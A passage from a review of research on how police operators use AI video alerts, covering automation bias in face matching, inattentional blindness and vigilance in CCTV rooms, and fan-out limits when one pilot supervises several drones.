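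The 70% figure is less certain than it looks. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) analyzed 12 studies more formally in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the FAA. They estimated 65%, but the data were compatible with anything from 39% to 72%. They found no reliable relationship between the benefit people got from an aid and its precision, hit rate or false-alert rate.

An even bigger problem for police use is that "reliability" means the share of all the aid's decisions that are correct, including decisions not to alert. Rein and colleagues assessed whether software that warns air traffic controllers about possible collisions was reliable enough. It passed comfortably when they counted a large set of harmless aircraft pairs for which it had correctly given no warning, but failed when they left those pairs out. Surveillance video consists almost entirely of harmless clips, so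 even the lenient detector from the earlier worked example, whose alerts were mostly wrong, would easily meet a 70% standard.

The crossover is therefore useless as a purchasing standard, but the studies behind it do justify comparing operators' performance with and without the alerts before assuming that the alerts help.

### Marked objects

Many alerts also mark a place in the picture, for example with a box around a person, which psychologists call target cueing. In *Target Cueing in Visual Search*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999) asked people wearing a see-through helmet display to find targets hidden in terrain. Cues helped them find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones.

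The most helpful cues can also do the most harm when they are wrong. In later research on searching with augmented-reality headsets, an arrow or small map showing a target's location helped people more than a picture of the target. The cues were rarely wrong, but when they were, people were more likely to follow the most effective cue without examining the images carefully.

These participants were searching for a known type of target, but a drone operator is often trying to understand a scene, so a box on the screen may cause the operator to miss more. If the box surrounds a man in a hooded top, the operator may not notice a person lying behind a parked car, and zooming in on the man would remove the car from the picture. Like the models in Shin's tests, the software may also omit what it was not instructed to detect, so in the worst case the software and the operator miss the same person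 for similar reasons.

### Checking computer face matches

The closest task to judging a police alert that researchers have studied in detail is probably deciding whether two photographs show the same person after a computer has given its answer. The person has the evidence in front of them and little else to do. People typically get 20% to 30% of pairs wrong when they don't know the faces, even with good photographs.

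Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces and no time limit. Some volunteers saw the pairs without labels. Others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", which they believed to be the decision of either a computer or a human. For every pair, half of the labelled group saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels were right half the time.

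Volunteers wrongly judged 25% of the non-matching pairs to be the same person when the label said "same person", compared with 19% when there was no label and 17% when it said "different people". The labels had a similar effect on true matches. Volunteers recognised 72% of them when the label said "same person" and 66% when it said "different people".

Howard and colleagues then asked whether the labels had stopped people from looking properly. A person comparing faces has a threshold, much like the software's, for how similar two faces must look before they answer "same". Inattention would have made volunteers worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, wherever that threshold was, but this ability did not measurably change. The labels instead moved the threshold, so volunteers who had read "same person" needed less similarity to answer "same".

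This complicates the explanation based on attention. A busy operator may fail to check an alert, but Howard's volunteers were not busy and apparently did look. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which studies automation bias in pathology, likewise notes that the bias occurs in single tasks as well as during multitasking, and that it may arise partly because the automated output is hard to verify. Giving operators more time may therefore help less than expected when the picture is ambiguous.

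Computers and humans swayed the volunteers equally. This is surprising because 18% of those asked about other people distrusted them to identify someone, while only 8% of those asked about computers distrusted them to do so. The equal influence suggests that what gets called automation bias is partly a general tendency to be influenced by any earlier answer. A dispatcher who says that a man has a gun could bias an operator just as a software alert could.

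In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested a much better aid. They showed 129 American adults 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After each pair disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw the software's answer and then gave a final one. The software was right on 92.3% of the pairs, and the participants knew this. Its help raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have reached 92.3% by always copying its answer.

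Participants lost accuracy both by accepting wrong advice and by rejecting correct advice. When the software was wrong, they abandoned many of their own correct answers, and the share of correct answers on those pairs fell by 31% to 45% of its starting level, depending on how long they had seen the faces. When the software was right and they had been wrong, the published counts imply that they accepted the correction only about half the time. At least 1,300 of the roughly 2,100 wrong final answers were on pairs that the software had got right, so rejecting good advice led to more errors in this experiment than accepting bad advice.

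Earlier studies found similar results. Fysh and Bindemann told participants to ignore the labels on the screen, but the labels still influenced them. Carragher and Hancock found that people often failed to correct a highly accurate system's mistakes and also overruled many of its correct decisions. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the software's answer had more influence when masks hid part of the faces. A person and a program could in principle do better together than either alone, if the person corrected the program's errors and let the program correct theirs. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* concludes from the few experiments on the subject that actual results fall far short of this.

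These results apply most directly to an operator who must decide whether a person on video is the one in an alert. They apply less well to number plates, which are easier to compare than faces. Hua's participants had to give their final answers from memory, so accepting the software's answer was more reasonable for them than it would be for an operator who can replay the video.

### Ignoring alerts that are right

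Researchers call the underuse of good automation "disuse". The most familiar form is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have received many false alerts respond slowly to the next one or ignore it.

Some distrust of alerts is reasonable. If eleven alerts in twelve are wrong, an operator who expects the next one to be wrong will usually be right. But it is a mistake to stop looking, because a check takes only 30 seconds and skipping it could leave an unconscious person in the street. Audits can also easily overlook cases where an operator ignored a correct alert. These are neither commission errors, in which the operator acts on a wrong alert, nor omission errors in the usual sense, in which the operator misses something because the software gave no alert.

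People also underuse aids that rarely err. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* gave participants an aid whose sensitivity corresponds to about 93% accuracy if its two kinds of error are balanced. The aid also gave an estimate of its certainty. Even so, participants combined its judgement with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people working together do, and they performed close to the level of the least efficient strategy the researchers modelled.

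Seeing an algorithm make mistakes can put people off it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm perform were less willing to bet on it over a human forecaster, even when they saw it do better than the human. A general dislike of machines doesn't easily explain this, since Howard's volunteers were more likely to distrust other people. The kind of task and a person's recent experience probably matter more.

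Distrust of one alert can also spread to others. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people fly a simulated drone mission while monitoring two gauges whose automated aids differed in reliability. Participants did not appear to judge the two aids separately. If operators behave the same way, a poor fight detector could make them slower to respond to an excellent plate reader on the same dashboard, and the plate reader could make them trust the fight detector more than they should.

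The same operator can therefore show both overreliance and disuse. Hua's participants showed both within about twenty minutes. In the 2006 experiment, the students whose aid gave many false alerts also showed both, responding slowly when it was right but still agreeing with about a third of its false alerts.

In a single incident, an operator could give an alert too little weight when deciding whether to look and too much when interpreting the video. On a night of fireworks, an operator who has checked nine false gunshot markers may wait before launching a drone to the tenth. If the video then shows a man running with something in his hand, the word "gunshot" on the dashboard may still make the object look like a gun. Telling operators to trust the system less might help them interpret the video more accurately, but it would make them more hesitant to launch the drone.

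A test that counts only how many false alerts operators catch can be misleading, because an operator who rejected every alert would get a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes this point about tests of AI use in general, and recommends measuring both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

Researchers can measure both by asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a common version of this method, which counts how often people abandon a correct first judgement after seeing a wrong suggestion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also records a first answer, in an experiment where people from the US Military Academy and the general public identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. In a live control room, the alert usually comes first, so nobody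 knows what the operator would have concluded without it.

### Experiments with current AI

Recent research mostly confirms the older results, even though modern AI is far more capable than a 1990s gauge monitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It adds that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

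The same report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. The effect of effort is worrying for dashboards, where an operator can often accept an alert with one click but may have to zoom, replay video or call someone to disprove it.

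Explanations from the AI do not necessarily solve the problem either. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Accuracy was no better than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence level.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Hua's participants benefited most from the software when they had seen the faces for only two seconds, and they changed their answers more often than when they had seen them for ten seconds. They did not accept significantly more of the software's errors, but it made only two at each viewing time, too few to rule out a difference. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds that earlier studies disagree, perhaps because the effect depends on the task.

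A person's confidence in their own judgement seems to better predict when they will follow a wrong answer. Hua's participants switched to the software's answer on 33% of the pairs it got wrong when they had only guessed, 15% when they had called their first answer "probably" right, and 7% when they had been definite. Drone operators are likely to be least sure of what they see in distant or thermal video, which is also where detection software has the most difficulty. They may therefore be most inclined to accept an alert when it is most likely to be wrong.

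## What watching many video feeds does to attention

Most participants in the experiments on trust had both the alert and the evidence in front of them. A control-room operator must first be looking at the right feed to see the evidence, and most rooms have far more feeds than staff. Research on this problem comes mainly from CCTV control rooms, whose cameras are mounted on walls and poles. It suggests that operators leave most feeds on a video wall unwatched most of the time, and miss a good deal even in the feed they are watching.

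### How many screens one person can watch

*Assessing the impact of CCTV* (Gill and Spriggs, 2005) evaluated 13 British CCTV schemes for the Home Office. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) cites figures from this research for 11 control rooms, which had between 27 and 520 cameras per operator and displayed up to 175 feeds at once.

Nobody can follow 175 video feeds at once, but the limit is less clear. In a 1973 experiment by Tickner and Poulton, which Stainer and colleagues summarise, participants watched prison camera feeds for suspicious events. They detected 83% of the events with four screens and 84% with nine, but only 64% with sixteen. Other experiments found that performance was already declining at four scenes.

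Operators seem to be aware of the problem. When Wallace and Diffley interviewed CCTV operators in the 1990s, 82% were confident they could monitor up to sixteen screens but no more, and half felt comfortable with up to four. Those who felt able to handle sixteen were probably optimistic, given how much Tickner and Poulton's participants missed with that many.

The number of screens is only a rough measure of difficulty, which may be why the experiments disagree. *See no evil*, a review of surveillance research by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, describes a 2017 study by Stainer's group in which people detected less as the amount of visual information increased, whether it was in one scene or spread over several. A single drone view of a crowded street could therefore be harder to search than four camera feeds of empty car parks. Participants in that study also detected important targets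 better than unimportant ones, and the gap widened as the number of scenes grew.

Results are worse in working control rooms than in the laboratory. In three rooms with static cameras, Gill and Spriggs's team observed over 108 hours of monitoring, and operators spotted only 17 incidents live, about one every six hours. Rooms with cameras that operators could turn and zoom averaged over 100 incidents in 48 hours, or more than two an hour. The team seems to have counted an incident whenever an operator followed a target for at least a minute, so many of the incidents were not crimes.

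Gill and Spriggs give two reasons for the difference. Operators found static cameras boring because they could not steer them, and one wall monitor typically showed 13 to 17 static cameras, compared with two to five steerable ones. Location probably matters too, because the car park scheme in the evaluation used only static cameras, and less happens in a car park than in a town centre on a Saturday night.

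### The selected screen

Stainer and colleagues recorded where two operators looked during ordinary work in the Tayside Police control room in Scotland. The room received about 100 feeds from the Dundee area and displayed them on a wall of 47 monitors, some of them split between four cameras or cycling through up to five. Each operator also had a "spot monitor", a single screen on which they could call up any camera. One operator had about ten years' experience and had taught the job to the other, who had two. Both wore a light eye tracker for 15 minutes in each of three shifts (morning, afternoon and night).

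In every session, the operators spent over 90% of their viewing time on the spot monitor. The more experienced one never looked at the wall in the morning or night session. When the operators did look at it, it was usually for one to four seconds, apparently to find something worth calling up.

The recording covers only 90 minutes and two colleagues in one room, and the share would surely differ elsewhere, but it shows how little a video wall may contribute. The experienced operator switched feeds about every 62 seconds and the other about every 27 seconds. At the faster pace, viewing all 100 cameras in turn would have taken 45 minutes. Viewing 520 cameras would have taken nearly four hours, and a fight can easily be over in one minute.

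The operators varied which cameras they watched instead of going through them in turn. For example, they ignored some nightclub cameras completely in the morning and afternoon but watched them a great deal at night. Stainer and colleagues infer that operators choose feeds from their knowledge of the city and of when and where trouble tends to start. In *Surveying the Scene*, Luff and Heath (1999) similarly found that staff in London Underground control rooms actively surveyed the stations instead of waiting for something to catch their eye.

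In earlier experiments, untrained people were as good as trained CCTV operators at predicting from a single video whether a situation would turn violent, so operators' expertise may lie mostly in choosing which feed to watch.

Whatever selects the feed therefore largely determines what the operator can notice. In Tayside, operators used their local knowledge to choose feeds, but on a dashboard that brings up video with each alert, the software can choose instead. This is an inference, since Stainer and colleagues did not study alerts. If it is right, alerts take over choosing feeds, which experienced operators do best, and leave them the part of the job at which they may be no better than a novice. The effect would grow with the number of alerts. Checking one alert for 30 seconds takes up the time in which the faster Tayside operator would have chosen about one feed, and an operator who receives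 alerts faster than they can check them has no time to choose feeds.

Operators do not always choose well which feeds to watch. Hodgetts and colleagues report that operators with too many feeds fall back on rules of thumb and personal prejudice, and often target young men, particularly those in hooded tops or baseball caps. An operator who spends several minutes following a teenager in a hood may miss something more serious on another camera. Many operators also get no clear guidance beyond an instruction to "look out for incidents". An alert for a person lying on the ground could therefore be an improvement, especially if it comes from a camera that staff rarely select. A department could test this by comparing the incidents its operators found themselves before and after it introduced alerts, though few departments are likely to have kept the records.

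### Missing what is in plain view

Operators can select the right feed and still miss an event on it, because people concentrating on one thing in a scene often fail to notice another, even if it is large and clearly visible. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris, participants counted the passes in a basketball game, and 56% failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it.

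In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) asked 84 infantry soldiers who monitored CCTV as part of their duties, and 87 civilians with no such experience, to watch a film of an alleyway and describe anything suspicious aloud, as if to a colleague on the ground. In the film, a group of actors pushed each other about and carried out an apparent drug deal, and one of them stole a bicycle. While this happened, a woman appeared at the back of the scene for nine seconds. In the version shown to half of the participants, she put down a suspicious parcel, and in the other version she was dressed as a pirate, with an eye patch and a parrot on her shoulder.

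Afterwards, 66% of participants either did not report seeing the woman or described her incorrectly. Some had noticed somebody but got the details wrong, including one who remembered a man with a saxophone. The researchers therefore also counted the people who had not mentioned anyone in the background.

| Share of participants who missed the woman | With a parcel | Dressed as a pirate |
|---|---|---|
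| Gave no correct description afterwards | 55% | 79% |
| Mentioned nobody in the background afterwards | 24% | 54% |
| Gave no correct description while watching | 70% | 89% |
| Mentioned nobody in the background while watching | 54% | 60% |

She was not hard to see. In a pilot test, the researchers told 20 people to look for her, and all of them found her. The participants were also watching one screen with a sharp colour picture, which is better than most operators get.

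Participants noticed the parcel more often than the pirate, probably because they were looking for security threats such as suspicious parcels. An alert could narrow an operator's expectations in the same way. An operator who opens a feed after the software reports a fight will be looking for a fight, and may then miss a parcel in the background as easily as participants missed the pirate. Näsholm and colleagues did not test this, but it fits the finding that marking one object on a display draws attention away from others.

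Experience made no reliable difference. The soldiers did slightly worse than the civilians with the parcel and slightly better with the pirate, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The soldiers watched CCTV for perhaps four to eight hours a month, so full-time operators might do better. But skilled observers in other fields also miss unexpected things. When Drew and colleagues added a picture of a gorilla to chest scans, 83% of experienced radiologists searching for lung nodules failed to report it.

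The problem also occurs outdoors, with events that matter to the police. Chabris and colleagues had people run after a man and count how often he touched his head. They staged a fight along the route, and 65% of the runners failed to notice it at night, as did 44% by day.

### Rare events

People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants search simulated luggage scans. Näsholm and colleagues report that the participants missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before deciding that something is there.

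Real events are rarer in street video than in any of these tests. This is a good argument for alerts, because they increase the share of real events among the clips an operator looks at. In the earlier worked example, that share rose from 0.1% to about 8% with the lenient threshold and 41% with the strict one.

Luggage scans differ too much from street video for the miss rates to apply directly, but they allow a rough illustration. The lenient detector produced alerts for nine of the ten real events. If the operator dismissed 16% of these as harmless, between seven and eight events would remain. The strict detector produced alerts for seven. If the operator dismissed 7% of them, between six and seven would remain. The lenient detector's advantage would shrink from two events to about one, and the operator would still spend an extra 46 minutes checking alerts.

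This adds to the case for stricter thresholds. Even an operator who isn't annoyed by false alerts could miss more real events because most of what they see is harmless.

### The 20-minute claim

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a person spends longer watching. Some researchers attribute it to boredom, but Grier et al. (2003) favour the explanation that watching for rare events is demanding and stressful, and uses up a person's capacity to process information. If they are right, an operator on a quiet shift may be tired from the watching itself, and a rest would help more than a more interesting screen.

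Companies that sell video analytics often quantify the decline in attention. According to Avigilon's *Enhancing Human Attention Span With Self-Learning Video Analytics* (2023), a 1999 study by Green found that guards miss up to 95% of activity after watching a video scene for 20 minutes. In *The Human Ceiling*, the security company Ambient.ai also uses the 20-minute figure to argue that AI should take over continuous monitoring.

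Green's guide to school security, available online from the US Office of Justice Programs, refers to experiments at Sandia National Laboratories about 20 years earlier on people who watched monitors for several hours a day. Green writes that most people's attention had fallen to "well below acceptable levels" after 20 minutes. Green's advice that schools not spend scarce staff time watching screens is sensible, but the passage contains no data, no reference to a published report and no mention of the 95% figure.

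Ambient.ai also cites experiments that Mackworth published in 1948. These are a classic demonstration of the vigilance decrement, but the participants were watching for occasional double jumps by a pointer moving round a dial, so the results are weak evidence of how long someone can usefully watch a street.

The 95% figure is also suspicious because most activity on CCTV consists of people walking past, and a good operator ought to ignore nearly all of it. The useful measure is the share of important events that operators miss, which does not seem to rise sharply after 20 minutes. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, some participants watched the alleyway for about two minutes and others for about 43, and the two groups missed the unexpected woman about equally often. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost nothing happened in the longer film until the end, and the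 participants may have become more alert when the actors arrived.

Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, found that detection declined over time among novices and generalist operators. Specialists maintained their performance for the first hour and then improved. Overall, participants detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms.

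The 20-minute figure is therefore unreliable, although attention does decline for many people. How fast it declines depends on the person and the task, so a department cannot use the figure to decide how long its operators should watch before a break. Operators may also perform poorly within the first 20 minutes, since Näsholm and colleagues' participants missed a lot in under two minutes.

### What alerts can add

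The case for alerts is strong even without the 95% figure. Donald and colleagues' participants missed half of what they were looking for, and operators in real control rooms hardly watch most of their cameras. Software can examine every connected feed all night at the same threshold. Even a mediocre detector could find a person who has collapsed in front of a camera that nobody has selected for three hours. Without the detector, there would usually be no attentive person watching that feed.

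Green's guide describes a simple version of this arrangement. A staff member waits for a signal that somebody wants to come in, then looks at the screen and decides whether to unlock the door, instead of watching it all day. The person makes one decision at a time, with full attention and a clear question to answer. Alerts from street cameras are harder to use because the question is vaguer and most of the alerts may be false, but the division of work is much the same.

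In the control rooms that Gill and Spriggs evaluated, 26% of incidents came from outside prompts, such as police contacts and the radio schemes used by shops and pubs. Operators found the other 74% themselves. Most live detection in these rooms therefore depended on operators choosing where to look without being told, though the figure doesn't measure how many incidents they missed. If a department adds AI alerts and its operators stop searching on their own, it may miss some of these incidents while catching others.

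Alerts would improve detection overall only if they caught more events than operators stopped noticing, and they may be a poor substitute for an operator's attention to some kinds of event. An experienced operator might watch a doorway because two groups had argued there the previous weekend, whereas a detector would produce an alert only when a fight began.

### Video from a drone

Hodgetts and colleagues distinguish proactive surveillance, searching for trouble that may never occur, from reactive surveillance, responding to a known incident. The CCTV research is mostly about proactive surveillance. An operator who sends a drone to a 911 call is doing reactive surveillance, with one main feed, a location and often a description of the person to look for. The low-prevalence effect should therefore be much weaker, and choosing among hundreds of cameras should be much less of a problem.

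Inattentional blindness could be a bigger problem, because a precise description gives the operator good reason to ignore anyone who doesn't match it. An operator looking for a man in a red jacket might disregard everyone else, perhaps including someone that man has injured.

Steering the camera probably helps keep the operator engaged, as it did in the rooms with steerable CCTV. But a steerable camera points in only one direction at a time, and Gill and Spriggs found that such cameras failed to record incidents outside their view. A drone that is following one person has the same limitation.

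Camera movement also changes what stands out. On a fixed camera, a person who starts running is one of the few things in the picture that moves quickly. When a drone flies or turns, the whole picture moves, and the runner is likely to be less obvious. An operator who has watched the same street camera for years also knows what it normally shows, but a drone may arrive over an unfamiliar back garden from a new angle. Hodgetts and colleagues note that operators lose some of their understanding of events whenever they switch views and have to work out what they are looking at. A pilot who looks away from the drone to check a new alert loses some understanding both when switching to the alert and when switching back.

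Poor picture quality may make long flights riskier too. Näsholm and colleagues cite an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people had to tell whether someone was reaching for a gun or a hairdryer. Detection declined over time when the picture was degraded but not when it was clear. An operator who watches small grey figures in thermal video for an hour may therefore get worse at recognising a weapon.

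## Supervising several drones at once

The operators described so far mostly dealt with one drone at a time. Permission to fly beyond the pilot's line of sight has generally been based on one pilot for each drone. In September 2025, however, the Las Vegas police obtained federal approval for a single pilot to fly several Skydio drones at once. The New York Power Authority, a public utility, followed in January 2026. On 26 March 2026 Skydio announced that 12 public safety agencies could now have one pilot fly up to four of its X10 drones, according to DroneXL (2026). The agencies include the police in New York City, San Francisco, Omaha and Brookhaven. Skydio did not publish the conditions of each approval with its announcement.

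Supervising several drones at once appeals to departments mainly because it lets them add docks without adding as many pilots. *Multi-Drone Operations*, a Skydio marketing article by Charlton, describes three likely uses. A pilot can send a fresh drone to relieve one that is low on battery, keep one drone outside a building while another flies inside, or send a second drone to a new call nearby. Relieving a drone adds little to the pilot's work, because both aircraft film the same scene and the overlap is short. A second call is much harder, because the pilot has to understand two unrelated incidents and can watch only one of them closely.

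Las Vegas pilots may seldom need to fly four drones at once. At about 76 deployments a day and 14 minutes a flight, the drones fly a combined total of nearly 18 hours in a 17½-hour working day, so on average about one is in the air at a time. Calls bunch together, but a shift with several pilots could usually give each incident its own pilot. The approval matters more to a small department with one pilot on duty, or to any department that uses it to employ fewer pilots.

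Skydio says its software lets one person manage four drones. One map shows every drone with its live video, flight data and nearby air traffic, and the pilot can take manual control of any drone with one click. A feature called Pathfinder plans routes around buildings and hills. If a helicopter approaches, the pilot can use Fleet Commands to pause, lower or land all the drones at once. Each drone also responds to emergencies on its own, for example by flying home when its battery is low or opening a parachute when it loses control.

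Nearly all of these features reduce the work of flying. The shared map may also help with watching, but it puts up to four live videos in front of one person. Four is few for a CCTV room, but each video may show an incident in progress that nobody else is watching.

### Federal approval

Sources disagree about how easily agencies get these approvals. In March, DroneXL described a streamlined process, and Charlton writes that agencies can now get approval in most circumstances. But Zoldi reports in *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* that John Meehan of the FAA told a conference of public safety drone users that the FAA still reviews police flights with one pilot and several drones case by case. By August, DroneXL was also reporting case-by-case review. The quick waiver that over 1,000 agencies obtained assumes one pilot per drone, and flying several requires a separate review.

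"Case by case" is therefore the more accurate description. The approvals announced in March all cover the same drone and control software, so the FAA probably did not have to start over with each agency. That may be why the process looked streamlined.

Meehan said that the FAA typically limits each pilot to about four drones, depending on the automation, human factors and the complexity of the mission. He ruled out a single template because control software differs widely between manufacturers. Applicants have to show that extra aircraft do not make a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground more likely, and that the pilot can keep track of the situation as the workload rises. These requirements mainly concern aviation safety. Meehan did not mention any requirement to show that pilots judge alerts as accurately with four drones as with one.

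A general federal rule on flights beyond line of sight, known as Part 108, could eventually replace some of these individual reviews. The FAA published a proposal in August 2025, and Congress required a final rule by 7 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA missed that date, and the rule was still under review on 8 December (Ryan, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The contents of the final version were not public when the FAA sent it for review in July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Until the government publishes it, outsiders cannot know whether it will limit the number of drones per pilot.

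### Estimating how many drones one person can handle

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's independence by its neglect time, which is roughly how long it can work acceptably with no help. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, set out an equation relating the number of robots to how long each one stays active and how long each interaction takes. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, adapted this kind of estimate for drones by adding the time a drone spends waiting for attention:

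FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

FO is the fan-out and NT is the neglect time. IT is the interaction time, which the operator spends on a drone that needs attention, and WT is the time the drone waits before the operator turns to it.

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 40 seconds of attention. While it flies alone, the operator has time to attend to three other drones for 40 seconds each, so the fan-out is four. Now suppose each drone also waits 20 seconds, perhaps because the operator is checking an alert. Each drone then takes up 60 seconds, the operator has time for only two others, and the fan-out falls to three. If the check takes 30 seconds, the equation gives 2.7, which in practice means two drones.

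Even without any waiting, four drones would keep this operator busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. (This figure is unrelated to the 70% crossover for unreliable aids.) Three drones would keep this operator busy 75% of the time, and two drones 50%. Two drones may therefore be a sensible number for an operator with a fan-out of four.

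Drones wait mainly because several need attention at once and form a queue, or because the operator does not notice that one needs attention. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting times in their simulation, the estimated number of aircraft an operator could handle fell by up to 67%, and unnoticed problems were the largest cause. Unnoticed problems still reduced the estimate by 36% in a highly automated version, where the software acted unless the operator vetoed it. Operators can miss problems through boredom and complacency as well as overload, so those who check too little can handle fewer drones. Cummings and Mitchell stress that the equation gives an upper limit, not a forecast.

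An operator's beliefs about the drones matter too. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long a person thinks it can. They found that people managed fewer robots than the two most common fan-out models predicted, and that the gap grows as the person's estimate gets further from the truth.

In the drone example, trusting a drone too much or too little could reduce the number of drones an operator can supervise. If the operator leaves a drone alone for 180 seconds when it can manage only 120, it waits for 60 seconds, and the equation gives 2.2 drones instead of four. If the operator distrusts the drone and returns after 60 seconds, the equation gives 2.5.

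The result also depends on why the drone needs attention. A drone hovering over a fight may fly safely by itself for ten minutes. If it then needs 40 seconds of attention, the equation gives a fan-out of 16. But an operator who looks away for more than 20 seconds could easily miss someone drawing a knife. With a neglect time of 20 seconds, the fan-out falls to 1.5, so the operator can properly watch only one such scene.

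Alerts could in principle solve this problem by letting the pilot look away from a feed until the software detects something. But the pilot then relies on the software to catch anything that happens on the other feeds, which is hard to avoid with four live scenes. Flying several drones therefore makes omission errors more likely, even if the pilot doesn't particularly trust the software.

### Decisions under heavy workload

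Most of the evidence on controlling several aircraft comes from military simulations. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) compared the largest numbers of vehicles that people had controlled effectively in earlier experiments. They divided the work into keeping the aircraft in the air, navigating, and managing the mission, which includes interpreting sensor data and deciding how to respond.

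All the experiments automated the first of these jobs. When software also helped with navigation and proposed decisions for a person to approve, that person could manage up to four or five aircraft. The figures of eight to twelve came from air traffic control and from one-way missiles and munitions that largely flew themselves.

A limit of four police drones is therefore within the range that people have managed in simulations, though near the top of it for this kind of work. However, most of these studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable, and observers can miss several poor decisions by a pilot who looks competent.

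In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell counted one type of wrong decision. They had 12 students and military personnel each supervise four simulated aircraft attacking a changing list of targets. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. Sometimes a message cancelled a target, and the participant had to keep the aircraft from attacking it. Participants destroyed one cancelled target in the quieter sessions and seven in the busier ones. The busier sessions had slightly more chances to make this mistake, nominally three against two, but not enough to explain the difference.

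Overloaded participants coped in different ways. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, took nearly five minutes to notice that one was circling, and missed six targets. Neglecting some aircraft worked better in the simulation, but a police pilot who did the same might leave an incident unwatched.

In the most automated version of the task, the software fired after up to 30 seconds' warning unless the participant vetoed it. Participants using this version best understood what was happening at the time, but they destroyed more cancelled targets than those using two of the three other versions. Cummings and Mitchell see this as evidence of automation bias. The evidence is weak because each version had only three participants, the difference was not statistically significant, and participants using the least automated version also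 destroyed more cancelled targets.

In their review, Cummings and colleagues describe another experiment that supports the idea better. People supervising simulated combat drones got used to approving the software's proposals, which were usually right, and they attacked more non-targets when the level of automation was higher.

Cummings and colleagues also cite American Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. The crews had about 15 seconds to veto the system's decision. But their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training, so they may have had little usable evidence that the system was wrong. If so, this was not automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' strict sense. A police pilot who has a few seconds to cancel an automatic launch while watching three other drones could be in the same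 position, although the consequences would usually be much less serious.

### Overload, boredom and the use of advice

In *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2019) had 101 students run a simulated mission with several drones that included two surveillance tasks. When the mission became more demanding, the students performed worse, felt more distressed and depended less on the automation, even though it was quite reliable. The researchers had expected them to depend on it more. Conscientious students were especially likely to override the automation, apparently because they wanted to take charge themselves. Giving the automation a larger role made students depend on it more but did not reduce their workload.

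Members of the same research group also tested a long and fairly undemanding session, in which 131 students supervised four simulated aircraft for two hours. The aircraft followed their routes automatically and sent back about one picture a minute, and an automated aid recommended an answer for each. The easier task was to count green diamonds on a map, and the harder one was to check whether the software had correctly marked enemy tanks, which looked only slightly different from friendly ones. The aid was right 60% of the time for about half of the students and 86.7% of the time for the rest. The researchers chose these values to fall on either side of the 70% crossover. Students had 20 or 30 seconds to confirm or change each recommendation, and also did small jobs such as answering messages.

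With the less accurate aid, accuracy on the harder task was fairly stable for 45 minutes and then declined for about an hour. It recovered in the last 15 minutes, possibly because the students could see on the map that the mission was nearly over. The decline was smaller with the more accurate aid. On the easier task, accuracy held up much better in the second hour. Students left more pictures unchecked after the first 45 minutes, and by the end they felt far less engaged, although they rated the workload low.

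The researchers measured dependence as the share of recommendations that students confirmed. One theory of fatigue predicted that tired students would save effort by confirming more of them. On the harder task, they instead confirmed fewer as time went on, particularly with the less accurate aid. They agreed too often at first and too rarely by the end, relative to the aid's accuracy. Since the students' own accuracy was also falling for much of this time, they were probably rejecting more good advice and not just catching more errors. The researchers suggest that judging the aid had become an extra task, which tired students dropped by ignoring its advice.

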